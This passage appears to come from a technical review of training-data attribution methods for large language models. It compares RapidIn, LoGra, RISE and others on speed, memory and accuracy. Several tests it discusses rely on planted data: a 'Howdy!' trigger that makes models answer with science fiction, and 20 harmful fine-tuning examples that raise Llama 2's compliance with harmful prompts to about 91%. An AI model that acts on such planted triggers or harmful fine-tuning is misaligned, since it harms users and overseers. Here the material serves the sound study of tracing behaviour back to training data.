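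Comparing RapidIn with influence functions helps check whether leaving out the Hessian reduces accuracy. *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (2026) says that methods that use the Hessian should give better estimates but require more computation. The trigger tests by Li and colleagues show little sign of this benefit. LiSSA and the plain inner product had the same accuracy in five of the six cases, while DataInf did better than the plain product in two cases and worse in four. Influence functions are therefore a useful comparison for RapidIn on large models, but their scores can't reliably be treated as the correct answers.

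### What planted examples can and cannot prove

Planted data gives researchers good evidence about the effect of a whole group of examples. In a test by Li and colleagues, the original Llama 2 model complied with 0.24% of harmful prompts. It complied with about 91% after fine-tuning on 20 harmful examples, but only 0.48% after fine-tuning on benign examples alone. The harmful group clearly caused the change, so a method that traces a harmful answer to benign texts has probably made a mistake.

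The plain inner product often made this mistake when harmful examples were rare. On Llama 2, its accuracy was 95% when half the fine-tuning examples were harmful, 29.2% when a quarter were, and 0.1% when 8% were. Random choice would have scored about 8% in the last case. For an answer about insider trading, the method's top result was an explanation of linear regression. The full Howdy test has a similarly low share of planted examples, about 9%, so a method does have to find a minority among many ordinary texts.

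The planted group's effect doesn't show which of its examples mattered most, and auPRC and auROC don't depend on the order within the group. A method could rank the most influential planted example last among the 5,000 and still get a perfect score, as long as every ordinary example ranked lower.

The Howdy test also doesn't check whether RapidIn can distinguish examples the model trained on from similar texts it never saw. RapidIn can score any text, because the inner product at the finished model does not depend on whether the text was in the training set. If researchers left out half the "Howdy!" examples during training but included them in the search, those examples could still score highly despite having had no influence on the finished model.

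The same difficulty applies to tracing a single word. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2025) illustrates attribution by tracing the word "Paris" in a query about where the painter Jacques-Louis David was born. The top training text states that David was born there. The match is convincing, but a text search for the painter's name could find the same passage. Establishing that the passage made "Paris" more likely would require retraining the model without it and without other texts that taught the same fact.

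## How has RapidIn fared in later tests, and what limits it?

Pan and colleagues retrained a model without the texts that RapidIn ranked highest, but they measured the effect on a whole test set rather than on a single word. They trained Llama 3.2 1B on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles. For each method they compared, they removed the 10% of the training text that the method ranked most valuable and retrained the model five times. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which should rise when useful text is missing. The comparison included LoGra, an influence-function method that also compresses gradients, and their own method, ALinFiK.

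| Text removed | Perplexity | Rise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.660 | |
| Random choice | 19.679 | 0.10% |
| BM25's choice | 19.681 | 0.11% |
| LoGra's choice | 19.708 | 0.24% |
| RapidIn's choice | 19.715 | 0.28% |
| ALinFiK's choice | 19.717 | 0.29% |

Removing the text RapidIn chose harmed the model about three times as much as removing random text, but all the effects are tiny. RapidIn's lead over LoGra is 0.007, or 0.04%. Pan and colleagues don't report how much the five runs varied, so even the gap between RapidIn and random choice is hard to judge. The effects are probably small because Llama could already predict similar text and the remaining 90% contains much of the same information.

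A larger retraining test by Ran and colleagues did not include RapidIn. They trained 384 models on random halves of a 2,000-example dataset and checked how well each method predicted the differences between the models. The best method scored only 0.20, where 1 would be perfect.

### Speed and accuracy against LoGra

LoGra compresses a gradient without first computing it in full. In a linear layer, which multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, the gradient is a sum over tokens. Each token contributes the product of two lists of numbers: the layer's inputs and the gradient of the loss with respect to its outputs. As *Follow the Gradient* (2026) explains, LoGra shortens both lists by random projection before multiplying them. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, shortening each list to 64 numbers reduces the gradient from 16.8 million entries to 4,096. LoGra then applies an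 approximate inverse Hessian, which RapidIn leaves out.

Pan and colleagues compared the two on the full Howdy dataset, using one GPU with 48 GB of memory. They adapted RapidIn to choose training data in advance, so the models had not yet trained on the planted examples. They ran 100 "Howdy!" queries and counted how many planted examples were in each method's top 5,000. A perfect method would find 5,000, and random choice found 439.

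| Model | Method | Planted examples found | GPU memory | Disk space | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 0.5B | LoGra | 3,512 | 27.6 GB | 159 GB | 118.7 hours |
| Qwen2 0.5B | RapidIn | 3,142 | 9.5 GB | 7.5 GB | 6.3 hours |
| Llama 3.2 1B | RapidIn | 3,272 | 19.3 GB | 8.4 GB | 12.5 hours |
| Gemma 2 2B | RapidIn | 2,967 | 40.8 GB | 9.8 GB | 22.7 hours |

LoGra ran out of memory on every model except the smallest. On the smallest, it found 12% more planted examples than RapidIn, but took 19 times as long and used 21 times as much disk space. The extra examples made little difference in training. After six passes through the data, the model answered 93% of "Howdy!" prompts with science fiction when trained on LoGra's selection and 90% when trained on RapidIn's. With randomly chosen data, it took 35 passes to reach 90%.

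LoGra's settings account for part of the time and disk space it used. The researchers processed one example at a time because LoGra needs so much disk space, and they note that larger batches can run faster. They also shortened each list to 64 numbers. Qwen2 0.5B has 168 linear layers in its main body, so LoGra stored about 688,000 numbers per example. At four bytes per number, 57,000 examples take up 157 GB, which is close to the measured figure.

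Smaller settings would narrow the gap. *Follow the Gradient* uses LoRIF, a successor to LoGra that shortens the lists to 32 numbers and then stores 64 numbers per layer. For Qwen2 0.5B, LoRIF would store about 11,000 numbers per example, compared with 65,536 for RapidIn.

ALinFiK found slightly more planted examples than RapidIn on all three models in the table. It uses RapidIn's compression to compute influence scores for 5,000 examples, then trains a small text classifier to predict those scores. Pan and colleagues report that it needs 12 minutes and 1.8 GB of GPU memory even for Llama 3.1 8B. The memory figure can't include computing the scores used to train the classifier, because the model's 8 billion weights take up 16 GB at two bytes each.

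### Why 8 billion weights did not fit

RapidIn ran out of memory on Llama 3.1 8B, although Lin and colleagues had run it on Llama 2 70B. Its memory use on the three smaller models, 16 to 19 bytes of GPU memory per weight, may explain why. Storing each weight and its gradient at four bytes apiece takes eight of those bytes, and temporary copies made during shuffling could account for much of the rest. At 16 bytes per weight, an 8-billion-weight model needs about 128 GB, and a 70-billion-weight model needs over 1,100 GB.

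The original runs therefore probably used some of the code's memory-saving options, such as a LoRA adapter, four-bit weights, several GPUs or moving gradients to main memory. At four bits each, the weights of Llama 3.1 8B take up 4 GB. Pan and colleagues don't say whether they used any of these options, so their result doesn't rule out running RapidIn on an 8-billion-weight model in 48 GB of memory.

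### Trained models and unseen data

In April 2026, Ran and colleagues compared RapidIn with their method, RISE, on the Pythia and OLMo model families, whose training data is public. RISE uses only the output layer, which turns the network's final internal state into a probability for every token. That layer's gradient is a product of the internal state and the error in the predicted probabilities. A forward pass provides both, so RISE needs no backward pass.

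For 5,000 examples on Pythia-1B, RapidIn built a 1.6 GB index in 27 minutes and answered a query in 8 seconds. RISE built a 61 MB index in 44 seconds and answered a query in 0.02 seconds. RapidIn's index is larger than we would expect, since 5,000 RapidGrads take up 0.66 GB at two bytes per number and 1.3 GB at four. On OLMo-3-32B, RapidIn ran out of memory, while RISE needed 73 GB. RapidIn used about 14 bytes of memory per weight on Pythia-1B. At that rate, a 32-billion-weight model would need about 450 GB, more than three times the memory of the largest GPU in the tests.

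For the Howdy test on Pythia-6.9B, the paper's summary gives RapidIn an auPRC of 0.475 ± 0.372. This is the average of two experiments, and the 0.372 is half the difference between their scores, not a margin of error. According to the appendix, RapidIn scored 0.847 on a model already trained on the planted examples. It scored 0.103 on the original model, which had never seen them, when the task was to predict which examples would be worth training on.

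In the paper's main comparison of resource use and accuracy, RapidIn's auPRC for the top five results on Pythia-1B is only 0.190. This matches the appendix's figure for unseen data, although the caption omits the setting. The corresponding figure is 0.820 on the trained model, the case RapidIn was built for.

The next table shows the appendix's auPRC scores for Pythia-6.9B, averaged over four lengths of result list. Besides the Howdy test, the tasks were finding medical texts among financial ones and finding well-written texts among junk (called Brain Rot). Each search covered 5,000 examples. TrackStar, from Chang and colleagues, adjusts gradients to account for the training algorithm before compressing them. Embedding similarity and BM25 don't use the model, so their scores are the same in both settings.

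| Method | Howdy, trained | Howdy, unseen | Medical, trained | Medical, unseen | Brain Rot, trained | Brain Rot, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RapidIn | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| TrackStar | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| RISE | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| BM25 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

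RapidIn did best on Brain Rot, with a combined score of 0.854 against 0.830 for RISE. It also clearly beat embedding similarity on the trained Howdy model, so at least in this version of the test it detected more than a general resemblance between texts. On the medical task, embedding similarity did as well as or better than every gradient method. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark covering data selection, toxicity and bias filtering, and fact tracing, similarly found that no attribution method was best on every task and that simpler methods were sometimes good enough.

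RapidIn failed on unseen data only in the Howdy test. The original model can presumably already distinguish medicine from finance and good writing from junk, but nothing would lead it to associate "Howdy!" with science fiction. This can't fully explain the failure, because RISE still found the planted examples. RISE works directly from errors in the predicted words, where words about aliens and spacecraft may stand out even before training.

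The result is also hard to reconcile with the earlier test, in which RapidIn found 63% of the planted examples before Qwen2 had trained on them. Pan and colleagues made one selection for all 100 queries, which can average out noise, while Ran and colleagues scored each query separately. But noise alone would not explain RapidIn's auROC of about 0.3, because it would give a value near 0.5. RapidIn tended to put planted examples near the bottom of the list. The models and queries also differed, and neither paper resolves the discrepancy.

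Neither test is fully independent. Pan and colleagues' paper shares three authors with the RapidIn paper, and Ran and colleagues' paper shares one, Zhaozhuo Xu. Each paper also compares RapidIn with a newer method that it introduces.

### Choosing layers or compressing all of them

RapidIn compresses gradients from every trainable layer, while RISE keeps only the output layer. Researchers disagree about which approach is better. Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) found in *Select or Project?* that a well-chosen subset of layers beat both random projection and the full gradient.

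The researchers used a model with 1.2 billion weights and 988 of its fine-tuning examples. Another model paraphrased each example, and the test was to use gradients to match the paraphrase to its original among five candidates with similar wording. They divided the network into 113 weight matrices and built up a selection by repeatedly adding whichever matrix improved the matching most. They argue that a method cannot rank influence reliably if it cannot match a paraphrase to its source.

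The full gradient matched 99.3% of the paraphrases correctly, which leaves almost no room for improvement. In a harder version, where the model wrote its own answer to each paraphrased question, the full gradient's accuracy fell to 21.8%, compared with 20% for guessing. With 988 queries, chance can easily produce a difference of that size. The best type of matrix averaged 25.6%, so choosing layers helped, but most matches were still wrong. A wrong match doesn't always mean that attribution failed, because another example may have had more influence on the new answer.

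By contrast, in *Efficient Sketches for Training Data Attribution and Studying the Loss Landscape*, Schioppa (2024) advises against using only some layers, having found that it makes influence scores inaccurate. Schioppa instead compresses the whole gradient with random signs, a fast mixing step and random scaling, and then keeps only part of the result. To save memory, the mixing step rearranges rows and columns within small blocks, much as RapidIn shuffles the rows and columns of a table.

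Both findings can be true because the studies measured different things. Schioppa measured how accurately a shortened gradient estimates the influence score, while Hinterleitner and colleagues measured how often it finds a particular text. If some layers contribute mostly noise to the matching, dropping them changes the scores but improves the search. This matters for RapidIn because its normalisation gives every layer equal weight, including those with little useful information. Random projection remains competitive, and *GraSS* (2025) describes its attribution results as state of the art.

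### Large gradients can hide the right example

Layer-wise normalisation stops one layer from dominating the score, but one token can still dominate a training example's gradient. Suppose in one layer a common phrase has the gradient (10, 0) and a phone number has the gradient (0, 1). The example's gradient is their sum, (10, 1). If a query about the phone number has the gradient (0, 1), its cosine similarity with the example's gradient is only 0.10. Normalising each token's gradient before adding them gives (1, 1) and raises the cosine similarity to 0.71.

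In *Tracing Privacy Leakage of Language Models to Training Data*, Liu and Yang (2024) found that this problem can be severe. They trained models on biographies of invented people and asked for details such as phone numbers and email addresses. When a model answered correctly, each method had to find the right biography. They confirmed that this biography influenced the correct answer most by retraining without individual texts.

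| Method | Qwen1.5, 0.46 billion weights | Qwen1.5, 1.84 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Inner product of gradients | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| Cosine of whole gradients | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Each token normalised | 66.9% | 68.1% |
| Each token and the whole example normalised | 70.2% | 78.8% |

Almost all the improvement came from normalising each token separately. Liu and Yang did not test RapidIn, whose layer-wise normalisation might do better than a cosine of whole gradients. But RapidIn also sums the tokens' gradients before normalising, so it could have the same problem. A user could not fix this in an existing cache, because a stored RapidGrad no longer separates the tokens.

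### Does leaving out the Hessian hurt?

RapidIn has had mixed results against Hessian-based methods. In Brain Rot tests by Ran and colleagues, EK-FAC scored an auPRC of 0.82 for the top ten results on Pythia-160M, while RapidIn scored 0.61 on the trained model and 0.68 on the original one. On the larger Pythia-1B, LoGra scored only 0.23, while RapidIn scored above 0.8 in both settings.

The researchers also tried TrackStar with and without a Hessian-style correction on Pythia-1B, before the model had trained on the data. With the smaller of two compressed sizes, the correction raised the top-five score on Brain Rot from 0.53 to 0.61 but lowered it on the Howdy test from 0.65 to 0.26. A better approximation might help RapidIn on some tasks, but these results are no reason to expect a consistent gain.

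Adding a correction to the compressed gradients would also raise a mathematical problem. The usual guarantees are that random projection roughly preserves plain inner products. *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (2026) points out that these guarantees don't, on their own, cover scores that use an inverse curvature matrix such as the inverse Hessian. The inverse Hessian also gives flatter directions more weight, so it can magnify small compression errors in those directions.

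### Access and scale

RapidIn needs both the model's weights and its training data. Many developers publish weights without the data, so outsiders cannot build a complete cache for those models. The public code also initially supported only the Alpaca dataset, and Pan and colleagues had to extend it to use WikiText.

In these two papers, RapidIn searched at most 57,000 examples, far fewer than a model sees in pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. Chang and colleagues used TrackStar to search a pretraining collection of more than 160 billion tokens. Split into pieces of 512 tokens, that collection would make about 310 million examples, and their RapidGrads would take up 41 TB. RapidIn also needs a backward pass for each example. At 0.4 seconds per example, its speed on Qwen2 0.5B, caching would take about four years on one GPU, or a day and a half on a thousand. A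 larger model would take longer.

Accuracy may also fall as the collection grows. Ran and colleagues mixed the Howdy dataset into a million web documents and searched the combined collection with RISE on OLMo-3-32B. RISE had been nearly perfect with 5,000 examples, but now only 5.9% of its top ten results contained "howdy!", compared with 3.0% for BM25. The researchers could not test RapidIn because it had already run out of memory on that model.
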